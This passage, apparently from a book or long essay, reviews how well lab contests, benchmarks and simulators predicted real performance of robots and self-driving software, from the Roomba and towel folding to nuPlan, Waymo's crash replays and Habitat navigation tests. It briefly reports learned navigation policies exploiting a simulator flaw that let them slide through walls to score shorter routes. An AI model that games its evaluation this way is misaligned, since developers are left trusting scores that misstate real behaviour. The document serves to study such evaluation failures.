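The early Roomba drove in spirals, followed walls, and turned in a new direction when its bumper touched something. It had no camera and no map of the room, but infrared sensors underneath kept it from falling down stairs.

Wandering like this works better than one might expect. If the brush follows an effectively random path and sweeps a total area k times that of the floor, the chance that it misses any given spot is about e⁻ᵏ. With k = 3 it misses 5% of the floor, and after a second run the next day, only 0.25% has been missed both times. Coverage is worse in real rooms because the brush misses the same unreachable corners on every run, but most owners could tolerate dusty corners.

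The Roomba was also light and slow, so its collisions did little harm, and an owner could free it from a cable in seconds. Most importantly, a mistake didn't undo the work the robot had already done. In the 20-step task described earlier, each step depends on the one before, so an error does far more damage. Most household chores are more like that task than like vacuuming, so the Roomba's quick success was a poor guide to when robots would do the rest of the housework.

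### Towels and laundry machines

Folding is a harder chore for a robot because cloth has no fixed shape, so the robot can't simply match what it sees to a stored model. In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a way round this in *Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues*. Their program found a towel's corners from its geometry in several camera views and ignored colour and pattern, which vary from towel to towel. A general-purpose robot with two arms and ordinary grippers picked up a towel dropped at random on a table, regrasped it until it held suitable corners, then folded and stacked it.

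The robot folded all 50 towels it was given one at a time, and also folded a pile of five. By the formula for clean records, its failure rate could still have been as high as nearly 6%, but this was an unusually good result for a laboratory robot. However, the robot was slow. A reader's comment under Boing Boing's *Robot folds laundry* (2010) gives the paper's average as 1,478 seconds per towel, or almost 25 minutes. At that rate the 50 trials took more than 20 hours, and most people who watched the robot saw it in a time-lapse video. Another reader asked what would happen if someone put a shirt in the pile. The towel trials are no guide to that, because the method relied on finding the corners of a rectangle.

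The Tokyo company Seven Dreamers tried to sell a machine that folded shirts. It unveiled a prototype called Laundroid in 2015, and according to The Japan Times (2019) people said they couldn't wait to buy one. The company eventually wanted a single cabinet that would wash, dry, iron and fold. Engadget (2019) reports that it meant to offer a simpler version that only folded and sorted. Geekspin's *Japanese folding laundry machine maker has gone bankrupt* (2019) puts the price at $16,000 and the time per shirt at up to ten minutes, so a load of 30 shirts could have taken five hours.

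Seven Dreamers filed for bankruptcy in April 2019 without having put Laundroid on sale. It had raised more than ¥10 billion and owed about ¥2.2 billion. A better-funded firm might have carried on longer, so the bankruptcy is only partly evidence about the technology. Its main rival, FoldiMate, was still showing a prototype that year. Counting from the Berkeley towel-folding robot, the lag for laundry folding had reached nine years and showed no sign of ending.

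### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

After its races for driverless vehicles, DARPA turned to robots for disasters such as the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011. It held the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks:

- drive a small vehicle
- get out of it
- open a door and go through
- turn a valve
- cut a hole in a wall with a power tool
- do a surprise task
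- cross rubble or clear a way through debris
- climb a flight of stairs

Twenty-three teams took part, and three completed all eight tasks. The South Korean university KAIST won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IHMC, a research institute in Florida, took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue took 55 minutes and 15 seconds. A person could probably have finished the course in a few minutes.

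Each team had two runs on successive days, and only the better one counted, so an unreliable robot could seem more reliable than it was. A robot with a 30% chance of completing the course on any one run has a 51% chance of completing it at least once in two.

The runs also involved a lot of human help. Operators sat out of sight of the robots and communicated with them over links that DARPA restricted. The Robot Report counted nine people controlling the fourth-placed robot, Momaro, during different tasks, one wearing a virtual-reality headset. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own accounts and found that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. Typically an operator marked an object such as the valve on a camera image, and the robot refined the marked position and carried out a movement that engineers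 had prepared for that task. Most teams had only one such plan for each task.

Operators also caused many of the failures. All of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. Atkeson and his colleagues found no evidence that fast movement made any robot fall, although speed had been suggested as the reason Tartan Rescue's robot fell. Instead, the time limit put pressure on the operators, who made mistakes when they hurried.

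Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes how an Atlas, a hydraulic humanoid that several teams used, fell while getting out of the vehicle and leaked fluid. The robot belonged to the software company TRACLabs, which had placed fourth of 22 in an earlier round held entirely in a simulator and finished ninth of 23 in Pomona. The two rounds had different sets of teams, so this is only weak evidence of how well the simulator ranked them.

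Many of the other failures came from small differences between practice and the event. KAIST's robot had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one used in practice. Another robot fell as it stepped off the rubble because its estimate of the ground's height was off by 4 cm. IHMC, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Atkeson's team all had software faults that they had missed in simulation and on full-size copies of the course. The Atlas hardware broke down every few hours or, at best, every few days, and Atkeson's team rarely had both of its robot's electric forearms working at once.

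That team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, was the exception because its robot did not fall. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes a controller that checked for signs of impending failure, froze the robot and gave the operator time to step in. The robot finished its first run with about 30 seconds left and performed much the same on both days.

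In their review, Atkeson and colleagues asked which robots would have been of any use where nobody could go in to rescue them. Among teams that attempted every task, they named only their own and Tartan Rescue. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but their criterion is reasonable, and it excludes KAIST, the winner. They also thought that none of the robots could have coped with Fukushima itself. They wrote that robotics researchers had produced many convincing videos, but that most robots did badly "in a situation where the researchers did not control the test".

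### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Disasters are rare and varied, whereas warehouse workers take products off shelves millions of times a day. Amazon already had robots that carried whole shelves to its workers, and from 2015 to 2017 it ran an annual contest for robots that could handle individual products.

In the first year, 26 teams came to Seattle. Each robot had 20 minutes to pick 12 products from the bins of a real Amazon shelf and put them in a container, with no human help. The teams knew all 25 possible products in advance. A pick earned 10 to 20 points depending on how many other items shared the bin, plus a bonus for awkward products. Robots lost points for dropping or damaging an item, or for removing the wrong one. The maximum score was 190 points.

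A team from the Technical University of Berlin won with 148 points. Its robot used suction and did not plan its arm's path in advance. It picked 10 of the 12 correct products and one wrong one. MIT came second with seven products and 88 points, and the third-placed team picked three products. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, report that about half the teams scored nothing. Two teams never got their robots working well enough to try. The other 24 picked 36 of their combined 288 products, or one in eight.

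Their account of the failures is as useful as the scores. One robot had looked very promising in the warm-ups. In the contest it was assigned an arrangement with a bottle of glue alone in the lower left bin, and its vacuum hose wound round its arm as it reached for the bottle. Another team taped an umbrella to its robot to keep out the hall's lights. The organisers had ordered identical products, but some rubber ducks arrived in plastic bags and others without. They let each team choose which kind to use, although a warehouse robot would have to handle both.

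In 2016 the bins were fuller, and Amazon added a stowing task, in which the robot moved products from a container to the shelf. Team Delft, from the Netherlands, won both contests. It scored 214 of 246 points for stowing and 105 of 185 for picking, where it tied on points and won because it had made its first pick sooner. Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues (2016), in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*, attribute the better stowing result partly to gravity, since some products always lay on top of the pile, within easy reach.

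The 2017 rules came closer to Amazon's actual problem. Half the products in each run were new to the teams, who received them 45 minutes beforehand. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) describes how the winning Australian team photographed each new product in seven positions, had software outline it, corrected the outlines by hand, and spent most of the remaining time retraining the vision program. The team's robot, also called Cartman, hung from a frame and moved in straight lines, which made collisions easier to avoid. In the final, it stowed 14 of 16 products and picked all nine of its targets, for 272 points.

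| Winner's run | Products handled | Time | Rate per hour | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, picking | 10 of 12 | 20 min | 30 | 17% |
| 2016, picking | 9 of 12 | 14 min 45 s | 37 | 25% |
| 2016, stowing | 11 of 12 | 7 min 10 s | 92 | 8% |
| 2017, both | 23 of 25 | 27 min | 51 | 8% |

Correll and colleagues put the human rate at about 400 an hour with very few errors, on a harder version of the task, since real bins hold many more products packed tightly together. The best robot of 2015 was about 13 times slower than a person, and the fastest run in the table was still more than four times slower.

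These rows don't establish a trend. The organisers made the task harder every year, so the 2016 picking robot may have been much better than its predecessor and still missed more. The samples are also tiny. If a robot misses one product in 12, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from 0.2% to 38%. To measure progress, Amazon would have had to keep the 2015 shelf unchanged and test each year's robots on it many times.

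### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

In October 2019, OpenAI released an uncut video of a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves. The hard part was carrying them out, because the hand had to turn one face at a time and roll the cube over to reach the next without dropping it. The policy controlling the hand had learned to do this entirely in simulation.

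Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, did not try to build one accurate simulator. They varied the simulated world so much that the real one would, with luck, look like one more variation. This is called domain randomisation. Earlier work had used ranges of variation that engineers chose by hand. The new method widened the ranges automatically:

1. Training began in one simulated world, calibrated to the physical hand.
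2. The program picked a property such as friction or the size of the cube, set it to one end of its current range, and tested the policy there.
3. If the average score over enough tests was above an upper threshold, the program widened the range at that end. If it was below a lower threshold, the program narrowed it.
4. The policy continued to train on worlds drawn at random from the updated ranges.

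By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest. The policy had a form of memory, so it could infer the cube's properties during a trial and adjust to them. In simulated tests, it was slowest on its first few moves and then sped up. Training used the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience.

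For the physical tests, the team chose one random scramble that took 43 steps, made up of 26 face turns and 17 rolls of the cube. Each policy had ten trials, which ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than 128 seconds on one step.

| Training and sensing | Average steps completed | Half the scramble (22 steps) | Full scramble (43 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, about two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
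| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months (best policy) | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Best policy, cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In all but the last row, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. In the last row, the hand relied on cameras to determine these angles, and the team had cut a corner off each centre sticker to help the cameras. With only ten trials, the zero in that row is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and the best policy's 20% represents two successes.

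Those two successes correspond to a 20% chance of finishing the 43 steps of a full scramble. If all steps are equally risky, the pⁿ formula gives a success rate of about 96% per step. To finish 95% of full scrambles, the hand would need to succeed at 99.88% of steps, failing about a thirtieth as often. Viewers couldn't have guessed this from OpenAI's video, which, like Tesla's, showed a single success.

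The study also shows why a simulator score can be a bad way to choose between programs. The vision program trained without randomisation misjudged the cube's orientation by only 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees on real images, which made it useless on the real hand. The program trained with randomisation was off by 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

Control policies showed a similar pattern on an easier task, turning a plain block to a series of target positions, up to 50 per trial. A policy trained on manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 targets in simulation and 2.7 on the physical hand. A policy trained for equally long on automatically chosen ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the physical hand. This comparison somewhat understates how well the simulator predicted physical performance, because the simulated test used much the same manually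 chosen ranges that the first policy had trained on. Across all seven policies tested on the team's current hand, the correlation between simulated and physical scores (Pearson's r) works out at about 0.69, so the simulator was some use for ranking policies but could not reliably rank those with similar scores.

The physical test was also unstable. One policy from OpenAI's earlier work had averaged 18.8 on the physical hand, but it averaged 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again. They thought this was probably because they had since modified the hand and the simulation. Each average comes from ten trials, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. A small change to the hardware can apparently make a policy perform much worse.

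### Familiar objects and the people who reset the scene

Slowness was the most visible weakness in these tests, but it is probably the least serious for a product. A machine that folds towels overnight can work slowly, and faster computers and motors help. Reliance on advance knowledge of the task is harder to eliminate. The Berkeley robot had not seen its particular towels before, but its software assumed they were rectangular. DARPA's teams knew the vehicle and the type of valve, Amazon's teams had a product list, and OpenAI's policy handled one cube in a cage built around the hand. Amazon's 2017 rules went furthest in removing this advantage, but still gave teams 45 minutes to prepare.

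Few of the tests were long enough to reveal a rare fault. The towel robot had 50 single-towel trials, each cube policy had ten, and DARPA's robots had two runs. Between trials, people dropped the next towel on the table, restocked the shelf, picked up the cube, or carried a robot off on a stretcher. The success rates don't include this work, but somebody would have to do it in ordinary use.

Roomba owners dealt with the robot's failures themselves and hardly noticed the effort. In a warehouse, that work costs money. Suppose a robot matches the human rate of 400 products an hour but fails on 8% of them, like the better contest winners, and a person needs 30 seconds to fix each failure. The 32 failures would take 16 minutes of work an hour, so one person could look after three robots. If the robot failed on 1%, the work would take two minutes an hour, and one person could look after 30 robots.

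## Driving datasets and simulators against behaviour on the road, 2012 to 2026

Few academic groups working on self-driving cars can test their programs on a real car even a few times, as robotics teams of the 2010s could on their robots. Since about 2012 they have therefore compared their programs on recorded drives and in simulators. Scores on recorded drives have often been a poor predictor of how a program drives in a simulator, and only a handful of studies have checked the simulators against real cars.

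### What the benchmarks score

| Benchmark | Material | What it scores | Does the program steer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Recorded drives | Separate skills, such as judging depth and finding objects | No |
| nuScenes | 1,000 recorded city scenes of 20 seconds each | Detection, tracking and forecasts; for planners, distance from the human's path and collisions along the proposed one | No |
| Waymo Open Dataset (motion forecasting) | Recorded traffic | How close the best of six predicted paths comes to each road user's real one | No |
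| CARLA | Artificial towns in a simulator | Trips completed and distance between infractions | Yes |
| nuPlan | 1,300 hours of recorded driving | Distance from the human's path, or safety, progress and comfort in a simulator | Only in its closed-loop tests |
| NAVSIM | Recorded drives | The collisions and progress that a proposed path would lead to | No |

A good KITTI score can show that a program finds the other vehicles in a picture. But Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that datasets of this kind can test only components, not a whole driving system. The planning tests on nuScenes and nuPlan seem to come closer to testing a whole system, because the program has to propose a path for the car. However, open-loop scores have misled people most on these planning tests.

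### How a small error grows

Suppose a program steers one degree too far to the right. On the road, the car would move about 1.7 cm sideways for every metre it travelled. After 46 metres, or just over three seconds at 50 km/h, it would be 80 cm off course, roughly enough to put a wheel over the line. In an open-loop test the car never drifts, because every new frame comes from the human's drive and shows it back in the middle of its lane, so the program scores an error of one degree each time. A program that alternates between one degree too far left and one degree too far right gets the same average error, although it would stay in its lane.

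Drifting also changes what the cameras record. Good drivers rarely straddle a line or point the car at the kerb, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A program trained on these recordings is likely to make larger errors once it has drifted.

A standard worst-case calculation gives an idea of the possible damage. Suppose a program gets a share ε of its decisions wrong while it is on the human's path, and a single mistake takes it into situations where it gets everything wrong. The chance that it has made a mistake by its t-th decision is at most εt. Over T decisions, the expected number of wrong ones is therefore at most

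ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2

An open-loop test of the same length would record an average of only εT mistakes. A 15-second drive with ten decisions a second has T = 150. If ε is 0.001, the open-loop average is 0.15 mistakes, while the closed-loop limit is 11.3, about 75 times as many. Real programs usually do better than that limit because they recover from some of their mistakes, but the open-loop score doesn't measure how often they recover.

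### Equal errors and unequal driving in CARLA

Codevilla and colleagues measured the effect by training 45 programs to steer from camera images in CARLA. The programs copied an automated driver that knew the exact position of everything in the town and also supplied the throttle and brake. The team tested the programs at several stages of training, in a new town and new weather, with 25 trips per test. They discarded the half with the worst open-loop errors and compared the errors of the rest with the share of trips completed.

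The usual open-loop measure, mean squared steering error on images from a forward-facing camera, had an absolute correlation of only 0.39 with driving success. The correlation rose to 0.54 with recordings in which the researchers had deliberately disturbed the steering, and to 0.77 with images from three cameras, two of them pointing 30 degrees to the side. These results fit the explanation above, since both kinds of recording show what the road looks like when the car is off course or pointing the wrong way.

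Two programs in the detailed results had the same mean squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 14 of its 25 trips and the other completed one. The study also simulated a developer's choice by picking the program with the lowest error from each of 12 sets of variants, and found the best driver in only six of them. When it picked instead by how often the steering error was large compared with the turn required, it found the best driver in ten.

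A program can also score well on average while doing poorly in difficult moments. On real dashboard-camera video, the best of three existing programs predicted the driver's action correctly in 83% of cases overall, but in only 51% of turns. Most of the video showed easier driving, so a program could raise its average without getting much better at turning.

All the driving in this study took place in a simulator. Codevilla and colleagues expected the weak correlation to carry over to real roads, but they had no cars to test this on.

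### Planning without looking at the road

Easy cases were so common in nuScenes that a planner could score well without using its cameras. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small program that received the car's speed and recent path but no camera or laser data. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used such data. However, a human had driven the recent path, so it arguably contained some information about where the human was going.

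In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the car's recent path from the inputs, leaving only its speed, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a command such as "turn left". They compared this version with UniAD and VAD, two much more elaborate programs that plan from camera images, and added a measure of how often the proposed path crossed the edge of the road.

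| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Paths that hit an object | Paths that hit the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

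The planner without cameras matched or beat UniAD on the two usual measures. Blank images reduced VAD's object-detection score to zero but moved its planned paths only about 9 cm further from the human driver's. When the researchers instead halved the speed reading and kept the original images, that distance grew to more than 3 metres. VAD was mostly extending the car's current motion, which works on nuScenes because the car is going straight in 73.9% of the data.

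The kerb measure exposes some of this, but a planner can also score well on it by barely moving. VAD hit the kerb less often when the researchers' input indicated that the car was stationary, because it then planned almost no movement. UniAD's optional final step, which adjusts the path to avoid other road users, raised kerb collisions from 1.72% to 7.83%, but the usual collision score alone would show an improvement, because collisions with objects fell from 0.62% to 0.51%.

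*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing as fast and useful, and attributes the odd results to the choice of test data and metrics. This is a fair explanation for nuScenes, and the side-camera results from CARLA suggest that better data helps. But even with recordings of difficult junctions, open-loop testing would still return the car to the human driver's path at every frame.

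### Copying the human and driving well on nuPlan

nuPlan made it possible to score the same planner both ways. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran several planners on 1,118 scenarios. The open-loop score depends on how closely a planner predicts the human's position and heading over the next eight seconds. In the closed-loop tests the planner drives for 15 seconds and earns points for progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and keeping its distance. A collision for which it is to blame usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero. All scores run from 0 to 100.

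The simplest planner was the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a formula more than twenty years old. It follows the middle of a lane and sets the car's acceleration by

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s* the gap it should keep, while a and δ are constants. The car speeds up unless it is near its target speed or too close to the vehicle ahead. PDM-Open, by contrast, is a small learned program that receives the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, but no information about other road users.

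| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (formula) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (IDM with look-ahead) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

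Across the first six planners, the correlation between the open-loop score and the score in reacting traffic is about −0.92, so planners that predicted the human driver more accurately tended to drive worse. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human's, which was safe but sharply lowered its open-loop score. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but once it was steering, its small errors compounded and it left the road.

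PDM-Hybrid shows that the open-loop score can have little to do with driving. Dauner and colleagues built it from PDM-Closed, a planner that tries out 15 possible paths and picks the best, by adding a learned program that corrects only the part of each plan beyond two seconds. The correction raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but did not change the car's movements, because the simulator's steering uses only the first two seconds of each plan.

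The closed-loop scores have problems too. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's own description, says IDM may have an unfair advantage because the reacting traffic uses a similar formula. That can't be the main reason for IDM's strong results, since it did just as well among recorded vehicles. But recorded vehicles do not react to the car being tested, and objects can appear suddenly if it gets ahead of the human driver's position in the recording. The planners also receive perfect information about the map and everyone's position. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan contest against 24 other teams, although the planner cannot change lanes.

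NAVSIM is meant to be as fast as open-loop testing while scoring a plan by its consequences instead of its similarity to the human driver's. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight methods on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.90, far higher than for earlier measures. But with eight methods, the correlation would still be 0.90 if the two benchmarks disagreed on the order of first and second, third and fourth, fifth and sixth, and seventh and eighth. NAVSIM can therefore separate good methods from bad ones but be of little use for choosing between close rivals. Its progress score predicts closed-loop results better (0.83) than its collision score does (0.45), because very cautious programs rank highly on NAVSIM but run out of time in the closed-loop test.

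### Forecasts from imperfect perception

A self-driving car has to plan around where other road users will go, and most tests of motion forecasting supply the exact past positions of those road users. *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (Xu, Chambon and colleagues, 2023) replaced these positions with the output of real detection and tracking programs on nuScenes. A forecaster's main score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls when the detector misses a vehicle or misplaces it by more than 2 metres, and when a prediction ends more than 4 metres from the vehicle's true position.

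The motion forecaster AgentFormer scored 0.388 with perfect inputs and 0.069 with UniAD's camera-based detections. Another forecaster, LaPred, also lost about four fifths of its score. The first version of the study, *Challenges of Using Real-World Sensory Inputs for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2023), also tested lidar-based detectors, and the best of them raised AgentFormer's score only to 0.112.

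Most of the loss came from vehicles that the detectors missed or put in the wrong place. For vehicles that UniAD found, AgentFormer's average error rose much less, from 1.85 to 2.53 metres. The published error counts imply a total of about 10,300 objects. UniAD missed 7,076 and the best laser-based detector missed 5,090, or about half.

The researchers then added artificial errors to perfect data, one type at a time. Errors in vehicle position did the most harm, while confusing one vehicle's identity with another's hardly mattered. That result is an average, and losing track of an object's history can still be disastrous in a single case, as it was in the Tempe crash, where Uber's software repeatedly discarded a pedestrian's past positions.

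In a separate test, replacing the perfect map with one drawn from the car's own sensors reduced LaPred's score from 0.760 to 0.302. Retraining on such maps raised it only to 0.499. These were research programs from 2021 to 2023, and companies' private systems may well do better, but no one can tell how much better from a forecasting score obtained with perfect inputs. The 2025 survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* still lists a benchmark with realistic inputs among the field's needs.

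### Waymo's scaling study

The best evidence in favour of open-loop scores comes from Waymo. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 programs of one design on up to 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The programs had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each received five seconds of traffic history and predicted the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds.

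The team used seven computing budgets, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest, and looked for the best mix of program size and training data at each. The prediction loss L of the best program fell steadily as the computing budget C grew, along the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that more computing would not remove. The fitted exponents imply that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the program about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The distances between predicted and real paths shrank as well.

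For the closed-loop test, the programs received a little extra training in following a route and then drove 30-second simulated scenarios, updating their steering ten times a second. Some of the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and others reacted to the car. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures decreased along the same kind of curve as the prediction loss, so programs with better open-loop results also drove better in simulation.

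This is compatible with the negative correlation on nuPlan, because the two studies compared different things. Dauner and colleagues compared planners of quite different designs, including some that could predict a human's path without knowing about other traffic. Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale of a single design. Open-loop error is probably a reasonable guide to progress within one family of programs but a poor way to choose between families.

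However, the closed-loop measure is rather close to an open-loop one, because two of its three kinds of failure are departures from the human driver's progress. It also counts all three together, so the curve doesn't show how fast collisions fell. The researchers warn that their data cover too narrow a range of computing power to establish a power law for the distance errors, which a parabola fits better. None of these programs drove a real car in the study.

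### Simulators checked against vehicles

In 2026 a few groups compared simulators with physical driving. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, scored six versions of its driving policy in a simulator built on a learned model of how traffic scenes develop. According to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the simulator ranked the six in the same order as tests on real vehicles did. The correlations were −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. Since the rankings agree, the correlations are presumably negative because the scales run in opposite directions.

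That is much closer to what a developer needs than a comparison between two computer tests. But with only six versions, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.99. The company checked its own simulator and offers the two faults as examples, so agreement may have been weaker for other faults. All six were also versions of one company's program, which is probably the easier case, judging by Waymo's results.

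*Cam2Sim* (2026) tests whether more realistic images make a simulator more faithful by running the same driving program in the real world, in an ordinary simulator, and in a simulator whose images came from a reconstruction of the real scene. The program failed every time in the ordinary simulator, which made it look worse than it was. It completed every run in the reconstructed one, along paths closer to those it had taken in reality. The results are preliminary, and a reconstruction of a place the car has already visited may not help with places it hasn't.

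*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which adapts published driving programs to real vehicles, includes a more limited check. Its simulator also generates camera images with a learned model. When generated images replaced real frames, the planner's planned position four seconds ahead changed by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop stayed the same in 99% of cases. The human driver's recorded path also completed all 90 test events without a failure. So the simulator rarely causes failures by itself, but the check does not show that a program that succeeds in the simulator will succeed on the road.

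### The Chandler crashes as a prediction

Waymo had used simulation much more boldly five years earlier. It collected records of every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, when humans were driving. According to Waymo's *replaying real life* (2021), the company excluded crashes its cars could not have encountered, such as those outside their operating domain. It reconstructed the rest and simulated what would have happened if its software had been driving one of the vehicles.

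Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes in simulations where it replaced the road user who had started the crash, according to 9to5Google. This is not very surprising, because a car that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights will not start many of the crashes that reckless drivers do. For simulations where the software replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* that it prevented 82% of the crashes.

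If Waymo's car were equally likely to be in either position, the two results would average 91%. Waymo later reported roughly 85 to 90% fewer serious-injury crashes on the road than human drivers. The simulation therefore gave a good early indication of the direction and rough size of the effect, when the driverless fleet had driven too few miles to measure it. A field reduction of 30% would have been strong evidence against the simulation's accuracy.

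The close match is partly luck, though, because the two percentages measure different things. The simulation began with crashes that humans had already had, so it could not include new kinds of crash that only a self-driving car would cause. If the software avoids a share A of human crashes and causes N new ones for every human crash, the reduction on the road is

R = A − N

With A at 91% and six new crashes for every hundred human ones, R is 85%. Only driving on the road can reveal N.

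The simulated crashes were all fatal, whereas the field figure also covers serious injuries. Fatal crashes probably involve more speeding and drunk driving, which are the easiest faults for software to avoid. Chandler is a suburb with wide, straight roads, while Waymo's later mileage includes the centre of San Francisco. The software also changed in the meantime. The 91% depends on the equal weighting. If three quarters of the cars in such crashes were responding to someone else's mistake, the same results would give 86.5%.

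## Robot simulators checked against physical trials, 2019 to 2026

Researchers can check a robot simulator more easily than a driving simulator, because a small robot can repeat a task hundreds of times in one room without endangering anyone. The physical trials are still slow. In a 2019 study of robot navigation, they took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took under a minute.

### Robots that slid along walls

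In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine policies on a small wheeled robot that received the coordinates of a goal and had to stop within 20 cm of it. They ran the tests in a laboratory with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements. They scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator that had hosted a navigation contest that year. Each policy made 45 runs in the laboratory and 45 in the simulator, with the same starting points and goals.

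They recorded how often each policy succeeded, and also a score called SPL (success weighted by path length), which rewards short routes:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest possible route, and p is the length of the route taken. A robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5.

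With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.60 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their physical success rates varied widely. One cause was that Habitat let a robot that drove into a wall slide along it, and measured its route as a straight line from the start of the slide to the end, even where that line passed through the wall. The policies learned to take these shortcuts, which were impossible for the physical robot because it stopped when it hit something.

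The researchers then looked for the simulator settings that best reproduced the physical results. They tried Habitat with and without sliding, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for SPL, and reduced the number of policy pairs in the wrong order from nine of 36 to five.

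The nine policies averaged an SPL of 0.57 in the real room. In the simulated replica, they averaged 0.67 with sliding and 0.52 without it, so the correction also changed the simulator from overestimating real performance to slightly underestimating it.

The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the team picked the best of 22 combinations using the same nine policies and runs that produced those correlations. In the best combination, the simulated robot moved perfectly, which is odd because no physical robot does. Kadian and colleagues suspect their model of movement errors was wrong.

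They also write that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously on a physical robot, but their results are less clear. The three policies trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 in the room, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it. Those three had also trained without movement errors, which may have helped them. In this sample, at least, sliding distorted the simulator's scores more than it harmed the policies. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) applied the lesson about scoring by turning sliding off for its tests.

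### Finding a couch in an unfamiliar home

A household robot usually has no coordinates to steer by. It has to find the couch. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, sent a robot into six homes it had never seen to look for one of six kinds of object, such as a bed or a television. They compared three approaches over 60 searches each:

- The end-to-end policy was a single neural network that turned camera images directly into movements.
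- The modular system recognised objects in the images, marked them on a map seen from above, and used a learned program to choose where to look next. Ordinary route-planning software then drove the robot there.
- The classical system built the same map but always headed for the nearest unexplored area.

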